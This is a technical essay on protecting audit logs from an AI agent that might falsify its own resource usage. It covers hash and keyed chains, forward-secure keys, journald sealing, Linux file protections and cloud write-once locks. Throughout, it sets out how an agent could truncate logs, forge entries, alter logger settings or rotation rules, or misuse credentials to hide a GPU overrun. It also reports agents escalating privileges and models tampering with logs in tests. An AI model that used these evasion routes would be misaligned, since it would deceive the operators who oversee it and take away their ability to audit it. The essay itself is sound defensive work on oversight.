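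The service therefore has to track its own position in the chain. In Ghosh's protocol, a signer outside the agent's control numbers and timestamps each record when adding it to a log that the agent cannot write to. On Sunday, the agent therefore cannot get a second entry 2 with a smaller amount.

The agent can still lie in a new entry. If it is the one reporting how much job C used, it can falsely report 3 GPU-hours, and the service will sign and store that figure correctly. In Ghosh's threat model, the agent holds no key, but it may submit any message for signing and report any result for its own calls. The signer labels results that come only from the agent differently from those reported by a separate program that ran the call, and a claim that rests only on the agent's word never counts as proven.

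Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of them false. In 72 cases, only the agent's own report supported a claim, and the verifier marked every one as unproven, as the rule requires. The protocol accepted 10 false messages, each citing a real event that a later one had undone, such as a software test that passed before the code changed. The same could happen in a usage log if an agent cited a real approval that someone had since withdrawn.

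All of this assumes an honest signer. Ghosh explicitly leaves a leaked log key out of scope and suggests separating the signer from the agents by user account, by machine or by trust domain. These options don't protect the log equally, because a separate user account does not stop an agent with administrator access.

### What a detection rate of 100% measures

In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), Fernandez tested a keyed chain that stores human decisions about whether a halted agent may resume. He tampered with logs of ten entries in five ways, 100 times each:

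- changing a field in a middle entry;
- deleting the middle entry;
- swapping the first two entries;
- replacing an entry's tag with random characters;
- forging the first entry's tag and copying the forgery into the second entry's link.

The verifier detected all 500 attempts. In the most elaborate attack, the forger copied the forgery into the next entry to make the links look continuous. This failed because the forger could not compute a valid tag for the first entry without the key.

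That assumption explains the result, because someone without the key would have to guess a 256-bit tag, with about a 1 in 2<sup>256</sup> chance of success per attempt. If the software works correctly, we wouldn't expect a miss in 500 trials, or even in 500 million. The experiment is a useful test for programming errors, such as a verifier that skips the first entry. Repeating each attack 100 times adds little, because the repetitions run much the same code. The 500 trials are not equivalent to 500 attempts by a resourceful opponent to get around the log.

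An agent that holds the key could make the same changes to the content and order of the entries, recompute the tags and pass verification every time. Fernandez's wider threat model includes an attacker who can read and write the running system's state but has no human's private key. If the log's key is part of that state, this attacker can delete or reorder decisions and repair the chain. The human signatures on individual decisions would still prevent the attacker from forging an approval outright.

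The tests also omit truncation. Fernandez writes that any deletion breaks the chain, but he deleted only middle entries. Removing the tenth and last entry would leave nine with valid tags and links, and nothing in the check he describes would reject them. In the GPU example, the agent would benefit most from removing the last entry.

Dos Santos is more explicit about how much his tests cover. In tests of his own tool, NeuroSploit, he altered, removed and reordered records in a plain chain, and verification caught each change. He still rates the tool's tamper evidence as partial, because outside anchoring exists only as a design and a full rewrite of the chain would go undetected. He also plans to test truncation, which he expects to detect without an anchor. That can work only if the verifier gets the expected head or length from another source, because a plain chain still verifies when its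 last records are missing.

In a separate test, the same tool started work on a target outside its permitted scope and logged the start as "allow". Verifying the chain would confirm that nobody had changed this entry since, but it would not show that the tool lacked permission.

### The access that each variant withstands

The comparison below assumes that the operator runs a clean copy of the verification program on a machine the agent cannot alter.

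| Variant | Agent with file access | Agent with administrator access |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain in a file the agent can write | can rewrite or truncate unnoticed | can rewrite or truncate unnoticed |
| Plain chain, with a genuine head and count out of reach | cannot change entries up to that head unnoticed | cannot change entries up to that head unnoticed |
| Keyed chain, with a key the agent's account cannot read | can only truncate unnoticed | can read the key and rewrite everything |
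| Signed chain, with a private key the agent can read | can rewrite or truncate unnoticed | can rewrite or truncate unnoticed |
| Signing service on another host that numbers and links the entries itself | can truncate its copy unnoticed, unless the service supplies the head and count | the same, and can also feed the service false new entries through the logging program |

An agent with file access can also submit false new entries to the signing service if the service accepts the agent's own reports. Recording the chain's head and entry count where the agent can't change them would make truncation detectable in the keyed chain too, but only for entries that existed at the time of recording.

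When the protection depends on a cloud service, an agent may be able to bypass it with account credentials. If the agent finds credentials for the account where the operator keeps the head, it can replace 2fa8 with 98c4 after rewriting the log, even if it has only file access on its own host. Administrator credentials for the signing service could let it reset the numbering and have the altered chain signed from the beginning.

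## Can a key that changes after every entry protect earlier records?

A log with forward security, unlike an ordinary keyed chain, protects earlier entries even from someone who steals the current key. The logging program replaces its key after every entry, or at fixed intervals, and destroys the old one. This works well against an intruder who gains access partway through, but an agent that controls the host from the start can defeat it.

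Hartung's 2019 dissertation, *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, credits Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with bringing the problem to wider attention in 1997. They wanted to check the work of a machine that its owner trusts at first and then sends into a hostile environment. They divided time into periods and gave each its own MAC key. The logging program computes each new key from the previous one with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It also numbers the entries within a period and ends the period with a marker that gives their total.

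### A new key for every entry

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), designed the scheme on which much later work builds. It involves a host that attackers may take over and a trusted machine that the host contacts only now and then. If the host is an electronic wallet, for instance, the trusted machine might be a bank's terminal. Logging works as follows:

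1. Before logging begins, the host and the trusted machine agree on a random starting key A<sub>0</sub>, which the trusted machine keeps.
2. For entry j with content D<sub>j</sub>, the host computes the chain value Y<sub>j</sub> = hash(Y<sub>j−1</sub>, D<sub>j</sub>), as in a plain hash chain.
3. It computes the authentication code Z<sub>j</sub> = MAC(A<sub>j</sub>, Y<sub>j</sub>) and stores it with the entry.
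4. It computes the next key, A<sub>j+1</sub> = hash(A<sub>j</sub>).
5. It destroys A<sub>j</sub>, so that no copy remains on the host.

The full scheme also encrypts each entry with a key derived from A<sub>j</sub>, which stops an intruder from reading earlier entries. To verify the log, the trusted machine starts from A<sub>0</sub>, computes every later key in turn and checks the codes.

An intruder might delete the whole log and claim that it never existed. The trusted machine can disprove this because it received A<sub>0</sub> and confirmed the start of the log. To close the log, the host writes a final record and destroys the last key. After that, even someone with full control of the host cannot change the log undetected.

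### The host falls after job B

Suppose the agent in the GPU example starts with file access but cannot read the log's keys. It gains administrator access on Thursday, after the host has logged job B. Entry 0 is the record that opened the log.

| Entry | Content | Key | Can the agent get the key on Thursday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | log opened | A<sub>0</sub> | no, only the trusted machine has it |
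| 1 | job A, 40 GPU-hours | A<sub>1</sub> | no, the host has destroyed it |
| 2 | job B, 60 GPU-hours | A<sub>2</sub> | no, the host has destroyed it |
| 3 | job C, not yet run | A<sub>3</sub> | yes |

If the agent cuts job B's amount from 60 to 30, it can compute a new Y<sub>2</sub>, but it needs A<sub>2</sub> to compute the matching code, Z<sub>2</sub>. It has only A<sub>3</sub>, the hash of A<sub>2</sub>, and cannot recover A<sub>2</sub> from it. The trusted machine can recompute A<sub>2</sub> and will find that Z<sub>2</sub> is wrong.

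Job C's entry has no such protection. When the job runs on Sunday, the agent can log 3 GPU-hours instead of 30 and compute a correct code with A<sub>3</sub>. The log then verifies with a total of 103 GPU-hours, so the overrun appears to be 3 GPU-hours instead of 30. The agent could also alter job B's entry if it took over in the brief interval before the host destroyed A<sub>2</sub>.

This protection depends on checking every code. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme lets an auditor verify the chain values on the host and send only the last chain value and its code to the trusted machine. They argued that a correct code on one chain value in effect authenticates all earlier entries. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), showed that this fails after a takeover. The agent can change job B to 30, recompute Y<sub>2</sub> and Y<sub>3</sub>, leave the old Z<sub>2</sub> in place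 and compute Z<sub>3</sub> with the key it holds. The trusted machine would confirm Z<sub>3</sub>, and the auditor would accept the false log. The trusted machine would detect the change only when it received the whole log and checked Z<sub>2</sub>.

### Three limits

Schneier and Kelsey describe three limits of their scheme. Nothing protects entries written after the takeover, because from then on the host logs whatever the attacker wants. The scheme is also unnecessary if the host has a constant, reliable and fast channel to the trusted machine, because the host could then send each entry as soon as it creates it. Finally, cryptography can only detect deletion, and only if the host eventually contacts the trusted machine. Preventing deletion requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout.

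How often the host should make contact depends on how often its owner expects a takeover. If the owner expected one every minute, Schneier and Kelsey would have the host send its entries at least once or twice a minute, so it would have to be online nearly all the time. An agent may make several tool calls a minute, and any of them could be an attempt to gain control. This suggests that a host that runs agents and has a network connection should send entries immediately and use the changing key to protect them during outages.

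The scheme also doesn't reveal when the takeover happened. Schneier and Kelsey say its main limitation is that an attacker who seizes the host can keep writing plausible entries. The attacker might even log a fake attack hours after the real one. In the example, the agent could take over on Thursday and write entries that suggest a break-in on Saturday. An operator who then trusted everything up to Saturday would be relying on two days of entries that the agent could have invented.

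### An agent that has control from the start

Forward security assumes an honest period before the takeover, and an agent with administrator access from the start leaves no such period. It can copy A<sub>1</sub> before the host destroys it and compute A<sub>2</sub>, A<sub>3</sub> and every later key. On Sunday it can rewrite the entries for all three jobs with correct codes, and the trusted machine will accept them. The changing key still protects only the entries the host wrote before the agent started. The operator could use this to protect the record of the weekly allowance, but not the record of what the agent used.

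Newer systems make the same assumption. *Nitro*, a fast logging system described in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), updates its secret after every message and keeps it in the kernel's memory. Its security definition assumes that the attacker cannot read the kernel's secrets before gaining administrator access, and covers only entries logged before then. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026), a security layer for agents, cites Schneier and Kelsey as an early formulation of secure logging and combines MAC-protected, chained entries with anchors. It claims no new cryptographic method, so using it in an agent system doesn't by itself remove the older schemes' limits.

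The assumption does fit an agent that starts with limited permissions and gains more, as two of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A logging program on the virtual machine they took over could have protected the entries it wrote before the escalation if it had changed its key after every entry and the agents had been unable to read the key until then.

The entry that records the escalation is particularly hard to protect. Many logging systems write, seal and send each message in separate steps, so that the programs producing the messages don't have to wait. An agent that gains control before the system seals a message can remove that message. Paccagnella and colleagues studied this race in 2020, and later designs shorten the delay before sealing by postponing other processing.

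Schneier and Kelsey also suggest replacing the trusted machine with several ordinary hosts that record one another's chain values and hold one another's starting keys. This makes it harder for an attacker who controls one host to alter its log. The safeguard would be weaker if agents controlled all the hosts, since the agents in the July incident exchanged messages and cooperated.

### Destroying the old key

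Forward security fails if an old key survives. Deleting a file may leave its contents on the disk, and a virtual machine snapshot taken on Wednesday could still contain A<sub>2</sub> on Sunday. An agent that recovered A<sub>2</sub> could forge job B's entry and every entry after it.

*SealFS* (Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz, 2021) presents a Linux file system that generates its keys in advance instead of computing each from the last. The administrator fills a large file with random data, copies it to a USB stick and locks the stick away. Each time a program adds to a log, the file system takes the next 20 bytes from the file as a MAC key, authenticates the new data and its position, and overwrites those 20 bytes. The paper describes this secure deletion as arguably the weakest point of the system. The auditor later repeats the calculations with the copy on the stick. At 20 bytes a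 write, a 32 GB stick has room for about 1.6 billion writes.

Because the keys are random and independent, the auditor can check one part of the log without recomputing all the earlier keys, but storing the keys takes more space. SealFS must also keep overwriting used keys in the background, since a single pass may not be enough. The researchers consider three to seven passes sufficient in practice on magnetic disks. On solid-state drives, overwriting may leave old data behind, so the operator needs the manufacturer's deletion tools.

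The auditor can also detect truncation by comparing the number of used keys with the number of records. If SealFS has overwritten three keys but the log has only two records, one record is missing, and the agent cannot restore the third key to hide this. The paper states that verification detects truncated logs, but its published pseudocode checks each remaining record and reports success without comparing the two numbers. An agent that removed both job C's data and its authentication record could pass the procedure as printed.

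A crash can also interrupt SealFS between its steps and leave a log that fails verification. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz acknowledge that nobody can then distinguish the crash from an attack. An option that forces every write to disk immediately reduces this risk but makes the system much slower.

### Keeping the key in separate hardware

SealFS needs no special hardware, so an agent with administrator access from the start could copy the whole file of unused keys. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) adapts the SealFS method to a hardware security module that never releases its keys, but the scheme then depends on that module. Other designs keep the logging keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers, or in an enclave, a protected area of the processor that the operating system cannot read.

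This prevents an agent that has always been administrator from copying A<sub>1</sub>, so it cannot compute the later keys. If the device advances the key and never uses a key twice, the agent cannot obtain a second code for job B. Some designs also include a counter that can only go up. If the counter stands at 3 and the log holds two entries, the operator knows that an entry is missing, even though the agent controls the disk.

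Like any separate signer, the device will still authenticate a false amount for job C, and its counter doesn't advance if the agent never reports the job. Separate hardware therefore gives an agent's earlier entries lasting protection but can't ensure that they are true. Hartung makes the same point about write-once drives and remote servers, since an attacker who controls the host controls what reaches them.

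Attackers have also broken into enclaves, as Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz point out, and robots and small embedded devices may lack suitable hardware. Most early enclave-based loggers focused on servers, but in *EmLog*, Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis (2017) built one for small devices and tested it on an ordinary ARM development board with three sets of log data.

### Cutting off the end

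An agent that takes over after job B cannot change that job's entry but may be able to delete it. Ma and Tsudik showed that the schemes of Bellare and Yee and of Schneier and Kelsey, along with a later public-key version, were as vulnerable to truncation as a chain with a fixed key.

In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the agent cannot add anything valid to the shortened log after the deletion, because the next entry would have to be number 2, whose key is gone. It cannot close the log properly either. The log therefore receives no more valid entries, which someone may eventually question.

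Jason Holt, who designed the public-key version, proposed revealing such silence with metronome entries, which record the time at regular intervals. Ma and Tsudik object that forcing a host to log at a fixed rate wastes computing power and storage, since real events come unevenly. That waste mattered for the medical implants they had in mind. A GPU host that logged the time once a minute would add 10,080 short entries a week, which seems a small burden for being able to notice within minutes that the log has stopped.

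Ma and Tsudik's own repair replaces the separate codes with a single running tag:

T<sub>j</sub> = hash(T<sub>j−1</sub>, MAC(A<sub>j</sub>, D<sub>j</sub>))

After each entry, the host overwrites the old tag and destroys the key and the entry's own code. When the agent takes over after job B, it finds only T<sub>2</sub>. To pass off a log that ends with job A as complete, it would need T<sub>1</sub>, which no longer exists and can't be recomputed without the destroyed keys. The host also writes opening and closing entries, so an auditor can tell a log that ended normally from one that somebody stopped.

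The old tags, like the old keys, must be erased with no copies left. If the agent could read the log while it had only file access, it might have saved T<sub>1</sub> on Tuesday and could put it back on Thursday. It could also get T<sub>1</sub> from a backup. This matters more for an agent that works on the host all week than for an outsider who has never seen the files.

A single tag also makes the log fragile. If a clean-up script damages job A's entry, the operator can no longer use the tag to verify that the entries for jobs B and C are intact. Hartung proposes a tag with some redundancy, which lets an auditor identify the undamaged entries as long as not too many others are damaged.

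Ma and Tsudik also proposed a version with digital signatures, which anyone can verify. They timed three signature schemes for it on a laptop, and the fastest took about 5.6 milliseconds per entry. Hartung later found attacks on the two fastest. His dissertation describes four attacks on three published logging schemes, which allow almost arbitrary forgeries or recovery of the secret key. Three of the attacks contradict security properties that the designers thought they had proven. The attacks don't affect the version that uses MACs, but they are a good reason not to rely on a scheme only because its paper contains a proof.

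### Sealing the Linux journal

The best-known practical use of changing keys is in journald, the logging program of systemd, which almost all modern Linux distributions install by default. In 2012, its developers added an optional feature called sealing. An administrator turns it on by generating keys and storing the verification key on another machine. The host then authenticates its log once per fixed interval, such as every 15 minutes, and destroys the key for that interval.

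Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, describe an attacker who breaks in at 8:35. The keys for 8:00 to 8:15 and 8:15 to 8:30 are gone, so entries from before 8:30 should be safe. The key for 8:30 to 8:45 is still on the host, so the attacker can forge an entry from 8:32. An agent that gained control within minutes of job B's entry might therefore still be able to change it. In return, an auditor can check one part of the log without starting from the beginning, because the verification key gives direct access to the key for any interval.

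In 2023, Dörre and Ottenhues reported three vulnerabilities that had existed since 2012:

- An attacker with the current key could forge entries for any earlier time, and the log would still pass verification.
- An attacker could, under some circumstances, cut sealed entries off the end of the log unnoticed.
- An attacker could hide sealed entries from people who viewed the log through a filter, for instance one that shows only a single service.

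The forgery vulnerability defeated the purpose of sealing, because an agent that became administrator on Thursday could have changed job B's amount as easily as in an unkeyed chain. The researchers demonstrated this with a program that received a sealed log and the current key. The altered log it produced met their criteria for a successful attack: it displayed different entries from the original and passed journald's own verification for at least as long a period.

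In *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, the first version of their analysis, Dörre and Ottenhues attribute the problems to the gap between the theory of the cryptographic building blocks and their use in a larger program, not to the building blocks themselves. The manual stated only that sealing "may be used to protect journal files from unnoticed alteration", without specifying what protection an administrator could expect. Dörre and Ottenhues wrote a precise definition of security, showed that journald did not meet it, and proved that a corrected design does.

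Dörre and Ottenhues contacted the systemd maintainers in January 2023. In March, the maintainers replied that none of the findings was a security vulnerability, and a few days later they stopped responding. The researchers published in June and submitted corrections to the code in August. The maintainers merged changes for the forgery and truncation problems in October and November, and released them in systemd version 255 that December. The US National Vulnerability Database's page on the hidden log entries, *CVE-2023-31437 Detail* (2023), still marks that finding as disputed. Dörre and Ottenhues asked for the reasoning behind the dispute and got no answer, so it is unclear whether the maintainers reject the researchers' definition of security or something narrower. Merging the changes suggests that the maintainers at least considered them improvements.

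Version 255 only partly fixes truncation, because the maintainers adopted a weaker fix than the one the researchers recommended. If journald stopped and restarted during the last complete interval before the break-in, an attacker can still remove the entries written after the stop. The researchers also wrote a fix for the hidden entries, but it isn't one of the two that the maintainers merged. An operator looking for job C should therefore read the whole log as well as any filtered view.

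The first version of the analysis also reports that a program can attach its own time to a message, and that the usual display shows that time instead of the one journald recorded. Verification did not check the attached time against the sealing interval. If a program under the agent's control dated job C's message to Monday, the seal would still be valid and the operator would see the 30 GPU-hours in the following week.

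## Can storage refuse to let the agent change what it has written?

Storage can refuse changes as long as the agent doesn't control the part of the system that refuses them. On the host, the kernel (the core of the operating system) refuses them, but an agent with administrator access can override it. Outside the host, a cloud provider can lock records until a set date, and none of its customer's users can lift the lock early. Refusing an edit also preserves the original record. A hash chain might show that someone altered job B's entry, but a store that refuses the edit still holds the figure of 60 GPU-hours.

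### Permissions and append-only files

On Linux, each file belongs to a user account, and its permissions determine which accounts may read or write it. The kernel checks these permissions whenever a program opens the file. They don't protect the log if the harness and the agent's tools run under the same account, because the kernel then treats an edit by the agent the same as a new entry from the harness.

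The usual remedy is a separate logging program with its own account. The harness sends the logger a message about each event, and only the logger can write to the file. The logger can get the sender's account and process from the kernel, so an agent with file access can't pose as another account. The log file's directory needs protection too, since Linux normally lets anyone who can write to a directory delete or rename the files in it, including files they can't edit.

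Many loggers open their file in append mode, which puts everything they write at the end. Append mode stops two programs from overwriting each other's entries, but it applies only to programs that use it. Any other program with permission to write to the file can open it normally and change job B's 60 to 30.

An administrator can set the append-only attribute on a file, and the kernel then prevents any program from overwriting, shortening, renaming or deleting it. Only a program with administrator rights can remove the attribute.

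An agent with write access to an append-only file couldn't remove job C's entry, but it could add a false approval for 30 extra GPU-hours. Combining the append-only attribute with a separate account for the logger therefore makes sense. The account limits who can add entries, and the attribute keeps even a faulty logger from damaging old ones.

Ordinary permissions are also weak because a file's owner can loosen them. Under mandatory access control, an administrator writes a policy for the whole machine, and the kernel applies it to owners as well. SELinux and AppArmor, the two best-known versions for Linux, distinguish appending from other kinds of writing. A policy could let the harness append to the log and deny the agent's tools access to it, even if both run under one account. But the policy would also have to cover every program the agent starts, and a coding agent may start dozens.

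### Protecting the logger as well as the log

If the agent can change how the logger works, it doesn't need to touch the log file.

| What the agent can change | What can happen while the log file stays protected |
|---|---|
| The logger's settings | The logger skips job C or sends its entry to another file |
| The rotation rules | A program with the necessary rights deletes old entries early |
| The logger itself, or code it loads | The logger writes 3 GPU-hours instead of 30 |
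| The instructions that start the logger | The logger doesn't run after the next restart |

Log rotation is an easily overlooked way for an agent to get entries deleted. Because logs keep growing, most hosts run a program that regularly renames the current file, starts a new one and deletes the oldest. If the agent shortened the retention period from, say, twelve weeks to one day, the program would delete job A's entry on Tuesday, and the kernel would allow it because the program has permission to delete old logs.

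The append-only attribute makes log rotation harder. The rotation program can't rename or delete the file until it removes the attribute, which requires administrator rights. The program's rules then need at least as much protection as the log. The operator could avoid this by letting the file grow, but must then keep the disk from filling up, because the logger can't record anything new on a full disk.

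The operator can protect the settings and programs by assigning them to an account that the agent can't use. The operator can also build them into a container image, the fixed template from which a container starts, and make them read-only inside the running container. The operator then has to build a new image to change a setting, which is inconvenient but prevents the agent from changing it.

Preventing an agent from changing its logger conflicts with how some agents are meant to work. Pirch and colleagues studied agents in the style of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. The main attraction of these agents is that they can extend themselves by installing add-ons or modifying their own code. If the logger is part of that code, an agent that is free to modify itself can also change the logger. Moving the logger into a separate program under another account lets the agent rewrite itself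 but not the logger.

### What deployed agents do

Pirch and colleagues use operating systems as a model for securing agents. They compare the language model to a user and the harness to the kernel, which decides what the user may do. Tools are like system calls, which programs use to ask the kernel to act, and add-ons are like programs. An operating system has to stay secure even when someone tricks a user into running malicious software, so the researchers argue that an agent's protections should hold even when someone manipulates the model.

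A kernel enforces its rules from below the user's programs, which can't change it. Many current agents lack this separation because the harness, the tools and the code that controls file access all run at the same level of trust. All four agents that the researchers tested processed input and enforced file access rules at the same privilege level. A harness like this can refuse a request to edit the log, but no lower layer enforces the refusal.

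Operating systems protect their logs with strict permissions, append-only attributes or mandatory access control. Of the four agents they attacked, the researchers found no equivalent protection in three and partial protection in NemoClaw. Tampering with the log in these attacks meant gaining more than permission to append to it, and the outcomes varied by agent.

| Agent | Overwriting the agent's code | Changing its configuration | Tampering with its log |
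|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| IronClaw | failed | succeeded | succeeded |
| Nanobot, with its sandbox on | failed | failed | failed |
| NemoClaw | failed | failed | succeeded |

NemoClaw builds its configuration into a read-only container image, but the log can't be part of that image because the agent has to keep adding to the log. IronClaw's developers made security a main goal, and it runs many of its tools in a sandbox (a restricted environment for untrusted code), but small mistakes still exposed its configuration.

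Nanobot was the only agent to resist all three attacks, although the researchers found no log protection in it. Its sandbox probably kept the agent's tools away from the log along with everything else. But the sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default. The researchers turned it on because the project's documentation recommends it, so the result doesn't apply to a default installation.

A more cautious model doesn't solve the problem. Pirch and colleagues ran the tests on OpenClaw and IronClaw with four models, and log tampering succeeded in every combination except OpenClaw with Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 withheld another user's secret in a separate test, but it tampered with the log on both agents. Deleting log entries can look like routine maintenance, which may be why the models seldom objected.

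The researchers recommend letting only the harness write to the log and using append-only or tamper-evident storage. For the agents they tested, that would mean separating the harness from the tools first. They reported the weaknesses to the developers, who may have fixed some since.

### Why administrator access defeats these protections

The kernel enforces every protection described so far, but it takes its rules from the administrator. An agent with administrator access can therefore remove the append-only attribute, change permissions and policies, edit the rotation rules or replace the logger. A strict mandatory policy can restrict some programs that run with administrator rights, but not an agent that also controls the policy.

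An operator who relies on an append-only file is therefore assuming that the agent will never have administrator access, and that assumption is less safe than it may seem. Many developers can run administrator commands from their own accounts, sometimes without a password, and an agent running under such an account can do so from the start. Other agents gain this access later, as two of OpenAI's did in July 2026.

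After a takeover, a changing key could still reveal edits to older entries, but nothing on the host could stop the agent from deleting them. To preserve the records themselves, the operator needs storage that the host does not control.

### From optical disks to object locks

Write-once storage, also called WORM ("write once, read many"), accepts a record and then blocks any change or deletion until a set date. A US financial rule on the records of broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) did much to shape it.

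In 1993, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed letting these firms keep their records on optical disks. As the SEC (1997) described, a laser burned a pattern into a metallic film on the disk. Nobody could restore the film, so the disk itself prevented rewriting. A few commenters objected to limiting the rule to optical disks, and when the SEC amended its record-keeping rule, Rule 17a-4, in 1997, it instead allowed any electronic medium that kept records exclusively in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format".

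Vendors later sold systems that stored records on ordinary magnetic disks and used built-in hardware and software controls to block changes. The vendors told the SEC that customers couldn't turn these controls off. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) accepted such systems, provided that they prevented anyone from altering or erasing a record during its retention period. Firms could then rely on these controls instead of burned film, and could reuse the disk space once a record expired.

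The SEC did not accept systems that only made changes less likely, such as passwords, or easier to notice, such as fingerprints of a record's content. A fingerprint reveals a change but doesn't preserve the original. By the SEC's standard, a hash chain on an ordinary disk would not have been enough, however reliably it exposed tampering.

Since a rule change in 2022, broker-dealers no longer have to use write-once storage, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023). They may instead use a system that allows changes if it keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of every modification and deletion and can recreate the original. This may be cheaper because it suits the business software firms already have. Such a system would be a poor choice for the log of an agent that can alter the record-keeping system, since the agent could also alter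 the trail.

Rule 17a-4 covers broker-dealers and some derivatives dealers, but it matters here because the large cloud providers designed or documented their write-once storage with it in mind. Amazon and Microsoft both cite assessments by Cohasset Associates, a records-management consultancy, that compare their products with financial record-keeping rules. Microsoft says it hired Cohasset to do this. The assessments are useful evidence of how the locks behave, but they don't test a whole logging system against an agent that has found a password.

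### Retention periods, legal holds and versions

Cloud storage services keep data as named objects, grouped in buckets. Microsoft's Azure calls them blobs and containers, but its containers are unrelated to the ones agents run in. Every request to read, write or delete an object goes to the provider's service, which checks for a lock before it acts. The agent's host isn't involved in that check, so administrator access to the host doesn't help an agent get around the lock.

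A retention period locks an object until a certain date. If the operator stores job C's entry with a retention period of one year, the service will not delete it until the year is over. *Locking objects with Object Lock*, Amazon's guide to this feature of its S3 storage service, also describes a variable period. The operator puts a hold on the object, and the year begins only when someone releases the hold. This would suit an investigation into job C, because nobody can know in advance when the investigation will end.

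A legal hold lasts until someone removes it. An object with both a legal hold and a retention period stays locked until both have ended. In Amazon's storage, any user with permission to place legal holds can also remove them, so a hold protects a record from an agent only if the agent's credentials lack that permission.

Most locks apply to finished objects, but a log keeps growing. The operator can save each entry or batch as a new object. Azure also offers append blobs, which only allow programs to add data. According to Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*, an optional setting allows additions to a blob under a retention policy while the existing data stays locked. The retention period runs from the last addition, so with a 90-day policy, a log that receives entries for ten days stays locked until 100 days after it began.

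Amazon's lock protects one version of an object but doesn't stop anyone from adding another under the same name. Suppose the agent uploads a new version of job C's entry that gives 3 GPU-hours instead of 30. The upload succeeds, and anyone who requests the entry by name gets the new version, though the original is still stored and locked. An ordinary delete request would also succeed, but it would only add a delete marker that makes the entry seem to be gone. The service would reject a request to delete the original version permanently.

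An operator who looks only at the current versions could therefore miss job C even though the lock worked. The program that checks the log should list all versions and treat a second version or a delete marker as a warning, since normal logging requires neither.

An Azure policy for a whole container can forbid overwriting. Azure can also lock individual versions, in which case deleting or overwriting a blob turns it into a previous version. That version keeps the retention policy it had at that moment, according to Microsoft's *Version-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*. For a resource log, forbidding overwrites seems simpler, because only one version of each entry can exist.

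### Who can lift a lock early

All three providers offer one lock that a sufficiently privileged user can remove and another that no user can remove before the retention date. The names differ between providers, and an operator who picks the wrong lock may not notice until a record is gone.

| Service | A privileged user can lift it | No user can lift it early | Deleting the whole account or project |
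|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | governance mode | compliance mode | possible, and it deletes the records |
| Azure | unlocked policy | locked policy | fails while a container under an active policy holds any blob |
| Google Cloud | unlocked policy | locked policy | impossible until someone with the right permission removes a block |

In Amazon's governance mode, only users with a special permission can delete a locked object, and they must explicitly ask to bypass the lock. Amazon's web console includes that request by default, so an administrator who deletes a protected log there might not realise it was locked. In compliance mode, even the root user, who has full control of the Amazon account, can't delete a locked object or shorten its retention period. The one way AWS names to remove the object early is to delete the account.

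An unlocked retention policy in Azure prevents users from changing or deleting data, so it can look locked in a quick test. But users with the right permissions can shorten the retention period or remove the policy, and then delete the data. Microsoft recommends unlocked policies only for short tests and advises customers to lock them, typically within 24 hours. Microsoft also states that immutable storage stops even account administrators from deleting data, but this is fully true of a retention policy only after someone locks it, and of a legal hold only until someone clears it.

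Google's lock applies to a bucket's retention policy. Once a user has locked the policy, nobody can remove it or shorten its retention period, and nobody can delete the bucket until every object in it has reached the required age. Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock* explains that locking also places a lien on the project that contains the bucket, which blocks the project's deletion. Project owners have permission to remove the lien.

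Only the stricter locks give much protection against an agent that might obtain an administrator's credentials. Governance mode and unlocked policies are useful against accidents, or against an agent whose credentials lack the permissions needed to override them. They also let the operator correct mistakes. With a stricter lock, if someone sets a ten-year policy on the wrong bucket, the operator may have to pay for ten years of storage.

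"No user" here means none of the customer's users. The provider runs the software that enforces the lock, so the customer has to trust the provider. A cloud company that let its own agents administer its storage systems couldn't rely on the lock the way its customers can.

### False, missing and unreadable records

Write-once storage preserves whatever it receives. If the first version of job C's entry wrongly gives 3 GPU-hours, the lock protects that figure as well as it would the true one. The SEC had a similar worry in the 1990s about handwritten documents, because forgery is harder to detect in an image on an optical disk than on paper. The current Rule 17a-4, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires firms that choose write-once storage to have an audit system that provides accountability for what goes in. A resource log needs such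 a system too, because anyone who discovers a mistake later can only add a correction.

The lock also doesn't protect an entry until it reaches storage, so the agent may still be able to change or suppress a record that is waiting on the host. Numbering the entries, like hash-chaining them, reveals a gap in the middle but not a missing last entry.

When the service encrypts the log with a key that the operator manages, someone can make the log unreadable by destroying the key, even if they can't delete the log itself. Google Cloud prevents this for keys in its own key management service, where nobody can destroy a key that encrypts objects in a locked bucket until those objects reach their expiry dates. That rule doesn't protect entries that the host encrypts with its own key before sending them. AWS and Microsoft describe no comparable safeguard in their guides to these locks, so their customers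 should check who can delete the keys.

Information attached to an object may be less protected than the object's content. Google allows users to edit some of an object's metadata, such as descriptive labels, while the object is under retention. A container policy in Azure also locks the metadata that users add. An operator who uses Google's service should therefore put the number of GPU-hours in the entry itself and not in a label.

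### Retention set too short

AWS says its shortest retention period is one day. Azure's is also one day, and Google measures the period in seconds. If the period is too short, the lock can expire before anyone checks the entries. Suppose the operator locks entries for seven days and adds up each week's use on the following Tuesday. By then, job A's entry from Monday of the previous week is no longer locked. If the agent can delete it, the remaining entries add up to 90 GPU-hours, which is within the allowance.

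The operator also needs to know which retention period applies when an object and its bucket each have one. On AWS, the object's period overrides the bucket's default, so a program with permission to set retention periods could upload an entry with a period of one day to a bucket with a default of one year. Customers can prevent this by setting a minimum retention period for the bucket. In Google's service, the object stays locked until both periods have passed.

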